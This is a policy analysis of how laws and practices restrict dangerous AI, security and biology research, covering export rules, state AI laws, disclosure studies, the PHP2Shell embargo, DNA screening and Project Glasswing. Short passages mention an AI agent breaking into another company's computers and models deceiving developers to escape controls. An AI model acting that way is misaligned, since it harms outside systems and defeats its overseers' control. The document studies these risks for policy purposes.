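In January 2025 the Commerce Department tried to control AI models directly. Its AI diffusion rule would have required licences to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it exempted weights that developers had published. Although the exemption was practical, it meant a company would have needed a licence to send a model's weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them for everyone. The department withdrew the rule that May, two days before companies had to comply. The government can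 still restrict individual models, as it did in June 2026 when it banned foreigners from using two of Anthropic's.

### What companies do with unreleased models

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, but excludes sharing it mainly for development or evaluation. A company can therefore give a model to outside testers without first publishing the report the law requires at deployment.

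SB 53 also regulates how companies use their own models internally. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The plan must describe how they review their safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company. They must also send the state summaries of their internal risk assessments, normally every three months. According to a legislative analysis, the California Legislature dropped a requirement to make these assessments public and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

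The duty to report incidents is narrower. Loss of control of a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an agent broke into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, the incident would have to meet another part of the definition to count. One part covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", so researchers can provoke a model into deceiving them without having to report it.

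SB 53 lets companies redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years, which at least preserves the evidence for a later investigation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed an amended version in March 2026 that closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that the act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so it can cover a model that has no customers there. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that developers will have 72 hours to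 report a critical safety incident. California generally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Both states exempt the reports from public records laws, which protects sensitive details but prevents outside researchers from learning from the reports.

In December 2025, President Trump tried to stop such laws by issuing an executive order to challenge state AI rules he considered burdensome, according to Alston & Bird. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and Congress had not overridden these laws by early December 2026. Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the order. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce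 RAISE Act* (2026) reported that New York's attorney general announced the unit in November.

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises instead. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in December that six of the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These commitments could improve controls on unreleased models, but they don't apply to universities or companies that haven't signed.

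### Two cases that ended early

American courts have twice come close to deciding whether the government can stop people from publishing dangerous technical knowledge.

In 1979 the political magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to secret documents and relied on public sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapon design even if a private citizen works it out independently. In *United States v. Progressive*, a federal judge blocked publication. He accepted that the article wasn't a do-it-yourself guide, but reasoned that wrongly allowing it might contribute to nuclear war, a graver harm than wrongly restricting the press. Six months later a newspaper printed similar information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine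 published the article.

No appeals court decided whether the judge was right. Even if he was, his ruling depended on a statute about nuclear weapons, and Congress has passed nothing comparable for AI research. The case also shows a practical problem with court orders, since this one bound the magazine but couldn't stop others from reaching the same result.

*Bernstein v. United States* began in 1995, when Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued because the government required an export licence before he could post an encryption program he had written. In 1999 two of three appeals judges ruled that the First Amendment protected his source code as speech and that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion. The appeals court then withdrew that ruling so that more judges could hear the case. The government relaxed its rules before they heard it, and the case ended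 in 2003 without a final answer. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said that national security can sometimes outweigh that protection.

Courts have not settled how this applies to AI attack tools. The judges who sided with Bernstein stressed that cryptographers read source code to exchange ideas. Security researchers read the code of an attack agent for the same reason, but a criminal can run it without reading it. Model weights are further from ordinary speech, because nobody can learn much by reading billions of numbers. A court could therefore protect a paper about an attack as speech, be less sure about protecting the code, and treat the weights as a product.

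### Laws that get in defenders' way

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation. It has no general exception for researchers who mean well. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who test for a flaw or try to correct it, take care to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to improve security. It doesn't protect someone who finds a flaw in order to extort the owner.

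The policy gives researchers only limited protection. State prosecutors don't have to follow it, companies can still sue, and the department can change it without asking Congress. It is also about security flaws, so it may not cover someone who tests whether a chatbot gives racist advice or explains how to grow a pathogen.

People who test commercial AI models also have to worry about the company's terms of use. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked AI companies to promise not to sue researchers who test models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing flaws. It also asked them to promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts for the testing, and suggested that universities could vouch for researchers in advance. Later that year, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for AI testers from the law against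 bypassing digital locks. It concluded that most of the problem came from the companies' control over their own services, which a copyright exemption wouldn't solve.

A safe harbour might encourage disclosure. Fear of losing an account may not be why the teams in Happe and Cito's audit that tricked commercial models stayed silent, but it can't have encouraged them to speak. Criminals could claim to be researchers, so a safe harbour needs conditions that are hard for them to meet. Portugal changed its cybercrime law in December 2025 to protect researchers who look for flaws and report them promptly, but not if they use phishing or deliberately damage a system. Those conditions would exclude most criminals, but also some useful research on phishing.

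Testing an AI model is hardest when the output being tested for is illegal. British law prohibits making or possessing sexual images of children, including realistic ones made by AI, so developers couldn't check whether their models would produce them without legal risk. In November 2025 the British government proposed provisions in its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to run such tests under strict conditions. The same bill contained a new offence of possessing or supplying AI tools designed to make these images. Requiring official approval even for testers with good intentions is sensible for images that almost nobody has a legitimate reason to make, but it would be slow and restrictive for ordinary software flaws, which thousands of people look for.

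### One attack agent under three sets of rules

Suppose an American university team builds an agent that breaks into computers on its own. The team writes software around a company's open-weight model, tests the agent on the university's isolated network, and posts the code publicly. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't cover the team, because it hasn't trained a model anywhere near their thresholds.

The EU AI Act's research exclusions would probably cover the laboratory work. Posting the code where Europeans can download it may end the "sole purpose" exclusion, and Pistillo cites legal scholars who think any public release does so. The team would then have another exemption under Article 2(12), which excludes systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under the Act's prohibitions or transparency duties. An agent that only exploits software flaws doesn't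 obviously fit any of those categories, though one that also writes to its victims might come under the transparency duties. The rules for general-purpose models wouldn't apply either, because the team didn't train the model. Even if it had modified the model, the Commission would normally treat it as a provider only if the changes used more than a third as much computation as the original training.

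Under American export rules, code that the team posts without restrictions counts as published, and the Commerce Department's controls generally no longer apply to it. If the team acts more cautiously and, like Czybik and colleagues, shares its software only with approved researchers, the code is neither published nor intended for publication. Since 2022 the department has controlled some software for delivering or directing "intrusion software", so the team might need a licence to send the agent to a colleague abroad, unless an exception applied. Restricted sharing could therefore involve more legal work than publishing the code.

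Under US computer-misuse law, the team doesn't need the Justice Department's good-faith policy for its experiment, because it had permission to attack the university's computers. Posting the code isn't normally a federal crime either, unless the team means to cause damage or help someone else commit a crime. British law is stricter. The Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply a tool "believing that it is likely to be used" for a computer crime. A British team that followed security conferences' advice to discuss likely misuse in its paper could give prosecutors evidence of that belief, although prosecutors also consider whether a tool has legitimate uses.

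Someone who downloads the agent and uses it to attack a hospital commits a crime in almost any country, but none of the three regimes would have required the American team to get permission before posting it.

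## Evidence on restricting research

A government that required permission to build or publish an attack would want to know how many attacks the rule prevented and how much useful work it stopped. No study has observed the misuse that a research ban prevented, because attacks that never happen can't be counted. Researchers have instead measured what attackers do when findings become public, mostly in computer security, and what happens to science when governments make it secret, regulate it or suspend it.

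### Attacks after publication

Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş found the largest effect of disclosure in *Before We Knew It* (2012). They searched records from 11 million computers for attacks that exploited software flaws before they were disclosed, and identified 18 flaws that had been attacked this way. According to Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026), the attacks had lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, and their volume then grew by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

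That pattern makes sense if a few skilled attackers knew about each flaw and disclosure revealed it to everyone else. But attackers already knew about all 18 flaws, and the study had no comparison group of similar flaws that stayed secret. Vendors often disclose a flaw by releasing a patch, and attackers can find the flaw by comparing the patched program with the old one. Some of the increase may therefore come from releasing the patch, which nobody wants to ban.

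Ashish Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang tried to separate these effects in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006). They used honeypots, decoy computers that record intruders' behaviour. When a patch revealed a flaw that had been secret, attacks spiked and then declined. When the flaw was already public, attacks fell after the patch, then gradually rose again. On average, flaws that were both public and patched drew more attacks than secret ones. The data are about two decades old, and decoys mostly catch attackers who scan the internet indiscriminately.

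In a 2015 study, Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham found that attacks began sooner, spread faster and reached more targets after full disclosure than after limited disclosure. The effect was greater when many flaws came out at once and defenders were busy. However, the total volume of attacks didn't change. If that is generally true, limiting disclosure mostly postpones attacks, and defenders benefit only if they use the extra time. The people who found the flaws chose how to disclose them, so the two groups of flaws may have differed in other ways.

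Allen Householder and colleagues examined 75,807 security flaws and found public exploit code, meaning a program that takes advantage of the flaw, for 3,164, or about 4%. The median delay before the code appeared was two days, but the mean was 91 because some took far longer. The 4% doesn't measure how many flaws criminals used, because public code may never be used in an attack and criminals keep some of their programs private. It does suggest that a rule delaying every publication would mostly delay findings that nobody was about to turn into public exploit code.

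Attackers also find flaws without reading about them. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite a study of 138 exploited flaws that were disclosed in 2023. Attackers used 97 of them as zero-days, before a patch was available. Restricting publication couldn't have prevented the first attacks on those 97, although it might have reduced later ones.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's own work shows how poor the underlying dates can be. They collected public records on 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation and could date a patch for only 15.7%. About two-thirds of their dates for first exploitation were really the dates when someone added the flaw to a catalogue, sometimes in a batch of hundreds. In an earlier run, one data source recorded the publication of exploit code as an attack, which affected 40% of the exploitation dates. A researcher who trusted such records could easily find that attacks follow publication,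 because many of the recorded attacks were really publications of exploit code.

### Repairs after publication

Publishing a flaw also puts pressure on the vendor to fix it. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora and three colleagues combined two databases of flaws and estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors patched faster than closed-source ones. The estimate could be too high if people tended to publish when they knew a patch was nearly ready.

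The threat of publication may be enough to get vendors to repair flaws. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives vendors 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it. In 2022 the team said that vendors had taken an average of 52 days to repair the flaws it reported in 2021, compared with about 80 days three years earlier. Vendors may have improved for other reasons, and Project Zero had no comparison group. The threat only works if researchers are allowed to publish, so a general ban on publishing attacks would weaken coordinated disclosure too.

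All of these studies compare ways of publishing a flaw that someone has already found. None compares outcomes with and without the search for flaws, so they are better evidence about when to publish than about whether to allow the research.

### The PHP embargo

The programming language PHP runs about 70% of websites. In 2024 a security audit found signs of a serious flaw in it, but nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server. According to the PHP Foundation, quoted by Greig (2026) in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, the developers couldn't agree on a repair, feared that the wrong one would break other software, and had few people who understood that part of the code. Work stalled and restarted for months.

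In 2026 security researchers used AI to build working attacks on this flaw and a related one. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, dates the report of the main flaw to August 27 and the final version of the repair, which changed 390 files, to October 18. The developers had left the flaw in place for about two years, but repaired it within eight weeks of learning that it was dangerous. The working attacks helped defenders in this case, and a rule against building them would have prevented the demonstration that persuaded the developers of the danger.

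The researchers and the foundation agreed to an embargo, a promise to say nothing until a set date. Whittaker (2026) explains in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that the aim was to get fixes to the largest web hosts first. The public release was planned for Thursday, October 22.

The secret came out on October 20 when, according to Daubois, someone posted the news anonymously on the forum Hacker News. The poster then removed it, but screenshots were already circulating. An image of the attack tool also leaked, and the security company watchTowr publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. PHP moved its release forward by a day. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the poster hadn't known about any restrictions. Swire had warned in 2001 that a secret shared so widely would probably get out.

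One company, Chainguard, had also released fixes early. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, reports that its chief executive justified this by citing reports of attacks. Barnes thinks those reports don't hold up and that the company made the wrong decision. A participant who believes attackers already know the secret has a fairly good reason to stop keeping it, and an embargo provides no obvious way to check whether that belief is correct.

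The leak itself caused damage. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) describes how a routine update became an emergency, and companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. For a day, defenders also lacked the information they needed to protect themselves. Daubois found that the most widely repeated tip was to switch off a setting unrelated to the more serious flaw, and that none of the write-ups he read mentioned the temporary measure that PHP's own advisory listed first.

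Attackers had started before the official release, but observers disagree about how early. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to October 17, three days before the leak. Whittaker cites a similar report from Amazon and infers that a few skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) dates the first suspicious request on OffSeq's decoys to about 16 hours before the patch, though the decoys were too simple for an attack to succeed.

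Many attacks followed, but most apparently failed. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) had counted 209,276 attempts from 414 internet addresses by October 28, but only two break-ins on its deliberately vulnerable machines, both from one address. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reached much the same conclusion. However, the attacks did harm real organisations. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports that China-linked hackers used the flaws, that attacks compromised 24 firewalls, and that one attack led to a breach of a network linked to the US government.

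Whittaker concludes that coordinated disclosure worked, because the embargo largely held and the expected wave of attacks didn't come. He also says that everyone was lucky, since the flaws were hard to exploit. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The embargo lasted 54 of its planned 56 days, counting from the August report, and the large hosts got their head start. But the head start, the difficulty of the attack and the websites going offline all reduced the attacks, so nobody can say how much secrecy contributed.

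### Whether attackers read the research

PHP is an attractive target regardless of what researchers write about it. It is much less clear whether criminals use academic research on AI attacks, and there is little evidence.

Some evidence suggests that attackers mostly don't use published research on attacking AI. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2023), Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues contrasted the elaborate mathematical attacks in academic papers with what criminals do to AI systems. In one case study, phishing websites had confused a commercial detector. The criminals had used simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo, that required no knowledge of the research.

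Attackers are much more interested in finished tools. In 2020 the security researcher Paul Litvak searched malware samples and attack reports for code from 129 publicly released hacking tools. He found that both ordinary criminals and state-backed groups used such code, especially parts that were easy to copy into another program. They rarely used tools that required a lot of expertise, even powerful ones. In 2025 the security company Check Point reported that within hours of the release of HexStrike AI, an open-source framework that connects language models to hacking tools, criminals were discussing how to use it. Those discussions don't prove that anyone broke in, but Happe and colleagues describe a real intrusion at Thailand's Ministry of Finance in which the attacker used an open-source harness.

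This evidence fits the view that releasing code is more dangerous than publishing an idea. But copied code leaves traces that an investigator can find, whereas an idea that a criminal picked up from a paper usually doesn't, so the studies would miss much of the influence of ideas. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a senior figure close to al-Qaeda's leadership, left a rare trace of this influence in a memo about biological and chemical weapons, which *The Wall Street Journal* later recovered from a computer in Kabul. He wrote that his group had become aware of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying how easy they were to make. This is an unusually clear example of Bostrom's attention hazard, and it came from public warnings rather than a laboratory method.

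Researchers who study attacks on AI seldom collect this kind of evidence. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology and found that coordinated disclosure and steps to reduce harm were not common practice. Like Happe and Cito's audit, the review covers how researchers behave, not what attackers do with the results. Investigators of real break-ins could help by recording which published tools and papers they find on attackers' machines.

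### Withholding data from models

Developers can restrict what a model learns instead of what people read. Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data for the model, an AI model of DNA from the Arc Institute. As intended, it performed poorly on sequences from those viruses, which also made it less useful to people who study them. Other researchers later restored part of the missing ability by training the openly released model further.

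Exclusion still has some value despite that result, because the recovery was partial and required someone to have the data and know how to use it. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues got a more encouraging result with language models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They removed text related to biological threats before training, and the models resisted extensive attempts to teach them the material afterwards, with no measurable loss in other abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in a prompt.

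In both cases the protection was weaker against people who had the missing information. Genomes of many dangerous viruses are public, so leaving them out of one model doesn't stop a determined person from putting them back. This supports Bloomfield and colleagues' idea of concentrating on new data that few people have. Both experiments measured how hard it is to restore an ability, not misuse, and an attacker might have no use for that ability.

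### The costs of secrecy and laboratory rules

The drawbacks of restriction are easier to study, because a slowdown in research leaves records. The largest natural experiment was during the Second World War, when the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret. The orders stopped the office from examining the applications and prohibited inventors from disclosing their inventions or applying abroad. They were most common in fields such as radar, electronics and cryptography, and the government cancelled nearly all of them when the war ended.

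The economist Daniel Gross compared patenting before, during and after the programme in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019). Firms that had received orders shifted their patenting away from the affected fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960, about fifteen years after the orders ended. Secrecy also made it harder to sell inventions and slowed later work that built on them, but it seems to have kept sensitive technology out of public view.

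Gross's results show that a temporary restriction can do lasting harm. They may overstate that harm, since demand for military technology fell after the war and firms had other reasons to change direction. The government also restricted specific inventions that officials had examined, which is more selective than banning a category of research. Patents are also a poor measure of academic work, because academics publish for recognition rather than to gain a monopoly.

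The best study of laboratory rules is *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (2010), by Beatrice Dias and colleagues. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress passed laws that required background checks, registration and tighter security for people who worked with the pathogens and toxins on the US government's select agent list. To look for the laws' effects, Dias and colleagues counted papers and authors for anthrax and Ebola, and used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium not on the list, for comparison.

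The numbers of papers and researchers rose after 2002, but funding rose much faster, and each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in research grants as before. This growth therefore doesn't show that the rules did no harm. Scientists also left the field more quickly than before, which didn't happen among those studying *Klebsiella*.

The rules probably caused only part of that increase. The government spent heavily on biodefence after the attacks, and some of the money went to new laboratories and equipment that produce no papers for years. A sudden surge in funding can also pay for weaker projects. Even so, the study makes it plausible that, under regulation, well-funded AI teams would keep publishing at greater expense, while a graduate student with a small grant might not start at all.

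### Two pauses in virus research

In October 2014, the US government also stopped funding some research on influenza, SARS and MERS. The pause covered work that made these viruses better at causing disease or at spreading between mammals through respiratory droplets, according to the definition quoted in CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding pause on gain-of-function research*. It affected 21 projects and lasted until December 2017, although the NIH eventually let about half of them continue.

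The exemptions suggest that even a fairly narrow definition covered work that officials wanted. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, whose team had made one of the two altered H5N1 viruses, told NPR (*U.S. temporarily halts funding for controversial virus research*, 2014) that he would start no new projects and would ask officials what to do about ongoing experiments. Accounts like his show that work stopped, but they can't show what researchers would have found or whether the work would have caused an accident.

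The 2025 suspensions were broader. After President Trump's order in May, NIH announced that it would end support for dangerous gain-of-function research in certain foreign countries and suspend other work that met the order's definition. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for tuberculosis and HIV research, reported that NIH had suspended more than 40 awards by July, at least 22 of them for work on tuberculosis. It also cited a letter in which an NIH official listed another 172 awards for possible suspension.

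Officials had flagged twelve of the tuberculosis projects as likely to make the bacterium resist treatment or escape detection. Treatment Action Group says most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find out how tuberculosis already does these things, and some were meant to weaken the bacterium. It also cites a *Washington Post* report that the NIH's deputy director overruled the agency's experts and added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that they had considered safe. A letter led by ASM similarly objected that the orders had stopped methods that tuberculosis researchers had used safely for more than 40 years.

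Both groups represent people who want the research to continue, but reporting in *Science* supports the basic numbers. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of the *Science* article by Reardon, says that 40 projects suspended in 2025 were still on hold under the new policy and that about half of them involved tuberculosis. Others studied antibodies against deadly viruses without using the viruses. The NIH had since suspended at least several more projects.

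Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it with antibiotics, so scientists don't generally expect it to cause a sudden, dangerous outbreak. That makes it an odd target for a policy aimed at catastrophic risks, although a strain that resisted more drugs could still do serious harm if it escaped. Tuberculosis kills about 1.3 million people a year, so each year of delay to a treatment that reduced deaths by 1% would mean about 13,000 more deaths. Nobody knows whether any of the suspended projects would have led to such a treatment.

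The number of suspended projects is a rough measure of how much the suspensions set back research. It doesn't measure how much money or time researchers lost, how many found private funding, or how many students chose another subject. The suspensions do show that officials applied a vague definition to a lot of work with little connection to pandemics. A ban on "dangerous AI research" with equally loose wording could also stop phishing studies and software testing.

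### Estimating misuse that didn't happen

More years of experience wouldn't settle whether a ban prevents rare disasters. Suppose a certain kind of research has a 2% chance each year of leading to a catastrophe, and a ban would cut that to 1%. Over 50 years, the chance of no catastrophe would be about 36% without the ban and 61% with it. A long period without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence either that the ban had worked or that it had been unnecessary.

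While such a ban was in force, its drawbacks would be easier to see than its benefits. Officials could count suspended projects and researchers could complain about them, but nobody could name a person the ban had saved. Restrictions may therefore look worse than they are. Officials also commonly make the opposite mistake of treating the lack of a disaster as proof that their rules worked.

Frequent harms are more promising to study because thousands of phishing campaigns and break-ins happen every week. Researchers could compare similar findings published after different delays and see which led to more attacks. An organisation that coordinates disclosure could choose the delay at random within a range that everyone considered safe. Random delays would avoid the main weakness of Mitra and Ransbotham's study, in which the people who found the flaws chose how to disclose them.

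For rarer harms, researchers can sometimes estimate one part of the problem, namely how likely attackers are to find a result without help. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation had access to more than 200 undisclosed exploits for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), and estimated that outsiders independently find and disclose about 5.7% of such flaws within a year. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used public records of duplicate reports and put the rate at 15% to 20%. Both methods miss discoveries that attackers keep to themselves, so the true rates are probably higher.

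In the hypothetical example of a finding with only a weak fix, withholding it was better if attackers had less than a 62.5% chance of discovering it on their own. Both estimates are far below that, which is a reasonable argument for withholding such findings, at least for a year.

But both estimates date from 2017, before language models could search software for flaws. A human found much the same attack on HAWK in the week that Anthropic published it, and someone was attacking PHP before the embargo broke. If AI has made independent discovery much more likely, a restriction that would once have kept a finding from attackers for years may now work for only months.

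## Evidence on restricting access and use

If attackers can soon rediscover a withheld finding, governments could let it circulate and control what people need to act on it, such as a capable AI model or a piece of synthetic DNA. These controls are easier to study than research bans because suppliers can count the orders they refuse. But refusing an order doesn't necessarily prevent an attack, since the customer may go elsewhere.

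### A simple measure

The share of misuse that a control blocks can be estimated from three numbers:

share blocked = coverage × detection × (1 − switching)

Coverage is the share of attempts that go through a supplier with controls. Detection is the share of those attempts that the supplier recognises and refuses. Switching is the share of refused attackers who get what they want by an uncontrolled route.

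Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 people try to misuse a product and 90 of them approach suppliers that check their customers. If the checks detect 80% of those 90, the suppliers refuse 72 people. If half of the 72 then find what they need elsewhere, the control has stopped only 36 of the original 100. A control that sounds thorough can therefore miss most misuse. Perfect detection would raise the number stopped to only 45, while halving the share of refused people who find another source would raise it to 54.

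The formula treats coverage as fixed, but attackers look for suppliers that don't check, so controls at 90% of suppliers may cover far fewer than 90% of malicious orders. It also leaves out delay. An attacker who needs six months to find another route counts as unblocked, even if defenders used those months to remove the weakness.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026. It gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they would have time to find and repair flaws in their own software and in open-source software. The project is an example of large-scale structured access.

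*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 participants, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, with 267 Chinese firms. None of the 267 could join because Anthropic's terms bar Chinese-controlled companies from all its models. Over the six months after the launch, the participants' disclosures of flaws rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms', or 36 extra flaws per firm each month.

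Most of these seem to have been new discoveries. The typical delay between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, which wouldn't have happened if firms had been clearing a backlog of old reports. The average participant's own staff found about 32 of the published flaws each month, up from four. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose even faster than the total.

The size of the effect depends on the comparison. Mosk also compared the participants with 26 large firms outside China, ending the comparison in May because some of those firms may have gained access in June. This comparison showed an increase of only about 40%, with weaker statistical evidence. These firms could already use strong American models, and the programme had been running for less than two months.

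Attacks appeared to fall sharply after the launch. Before it, attackers exploited 1.4% of the participants' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. The share of zero-days, which are flaws already under attack when disclosed, fell by about 70%.

But the number of exploited flaws didn't change relative to the large firms outside China. Both before and after the launch, participants together disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. If disclosures rise by 120% and attackers exploit the same number, the exploited share falls from 1.4% to about 0.6% without anyone preventing an attack, which would account for most of the decline.

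Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established". A real reduction might take longer to appear, because attackers had probably developed many of that summer's zero-days before the launch. The data rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction. The safest conclusion is that defenders found many more flaws and that publishing them didn't cause an obvious surge in attacks. This is fairly good news, since attacks have sometimes risen sharply after disclosure.

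The study compares firms with and without access to Mythos Preview, not restricted release with open release. Attackers had no authorised access to the model, whichever firm they targeted, so the data can't show what they would have done with it. Landolt and colleagues compared the two release policies, but only in a simulation.

Restricted access also affected people outside the programme. Many independent researchers earn money by reporting flaws to software companies, and they now had to compete with Mythos Preview. Mosk followed 7,237 of them. Those who had worked only on participants' software reported 57% fewer flaws in that software after the launch, though part of the drop may continue an earlier trend. They reported about two and a half times as many flaws as before in the software of other companies outside China. Companies without the model may therefore have benefited from it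 indirectly.

### Fixing the flaws

In Mosk's data, software companies in the programme fixed reported flaws about as quickly as before. But the data include only flaws that were fixed and disclosed, so they would not show an increase in unfixed ones.

Anthropic's public ledger of flaws in open-source software suggests a backlog of unfixed flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic or its partners had reported to the software's maintainers, a repair rate of about 4%. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings since September, but only 15 fixes.

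Most of those findings hadn't reached a maintainer. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate flaws in the ledger and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company doesn't have enough people to check what its models find. VulnCheck doubts that the confirmed share is as good as it looks, because the ledger also contains 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. It also says that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from the new scanning service.

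Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. This omission helps reconcile the ledger with Mosk's results. Large companies with paid security teams apparently kept up, while open-source projects, which often depend on a few volunteers, fell far behind. Early access therefore works best for defenders who are already well staffed. A company that offers it to smaller projects may also need to pay for people to check and fix what the model finds.

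### Screening DNA orders

When a DNA supplier's software matches an order to a known dangerous sequence, staff check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for it. Federal guidance from the health department's preparedness office, ASPR, also recommends that everyone involved keep records of transfers. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces screening to the poliovirus synthesis of 2002. Companies began using screening software voluntarily a few years later.

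Tests of detection have produced very different results. In Wittmann and colleagues' study, updated screening programs caught about 97% of the AI-altered sequences most likely to work. But when Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, 36 shipped the order. That test was coordinated with the FBI and made public in 2024.

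Wittmann and colleagues tested software on complete sequences. The MIT team tested companies' whole procedure, including their judgement about the customer, against someone trying to hide the purpose of an order. The MIT figure is probably closer to what a determined attacker would have faced at the time, though suppliers may have improved since. The 97% measures only the software, so it would be a mistake to use it in the formula as a measure of the whole system.

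*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. The organisation wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If attackers chose suppliers at random, meeting these targets would stop about 72% of malicious orders before any attackers switched suppliers.

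Attackers won't choose at random if they know which suppliers are careless. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and public statements to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. A use control can thus create its own information hazard. For example, publishing a list of the suppliers that failed a test would pressure them to improve, but it would also show attackers where to place their orders. Testers could instead give each supplier its own results and publish only the overall failure rate.

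### The American screening policy

The White House issued a DNA screening policy on November 5, 2026. Anyone with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop machines for making DNA, from certified suppliers, according to the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

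Certified suppliers must:

- screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- verify their customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

NIST will also test suppliers and screening programs by imitating attackers, which should produce better estimates of detection than suppliers' own assurances. The penalties resemble those in the July policy on pathogen research, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

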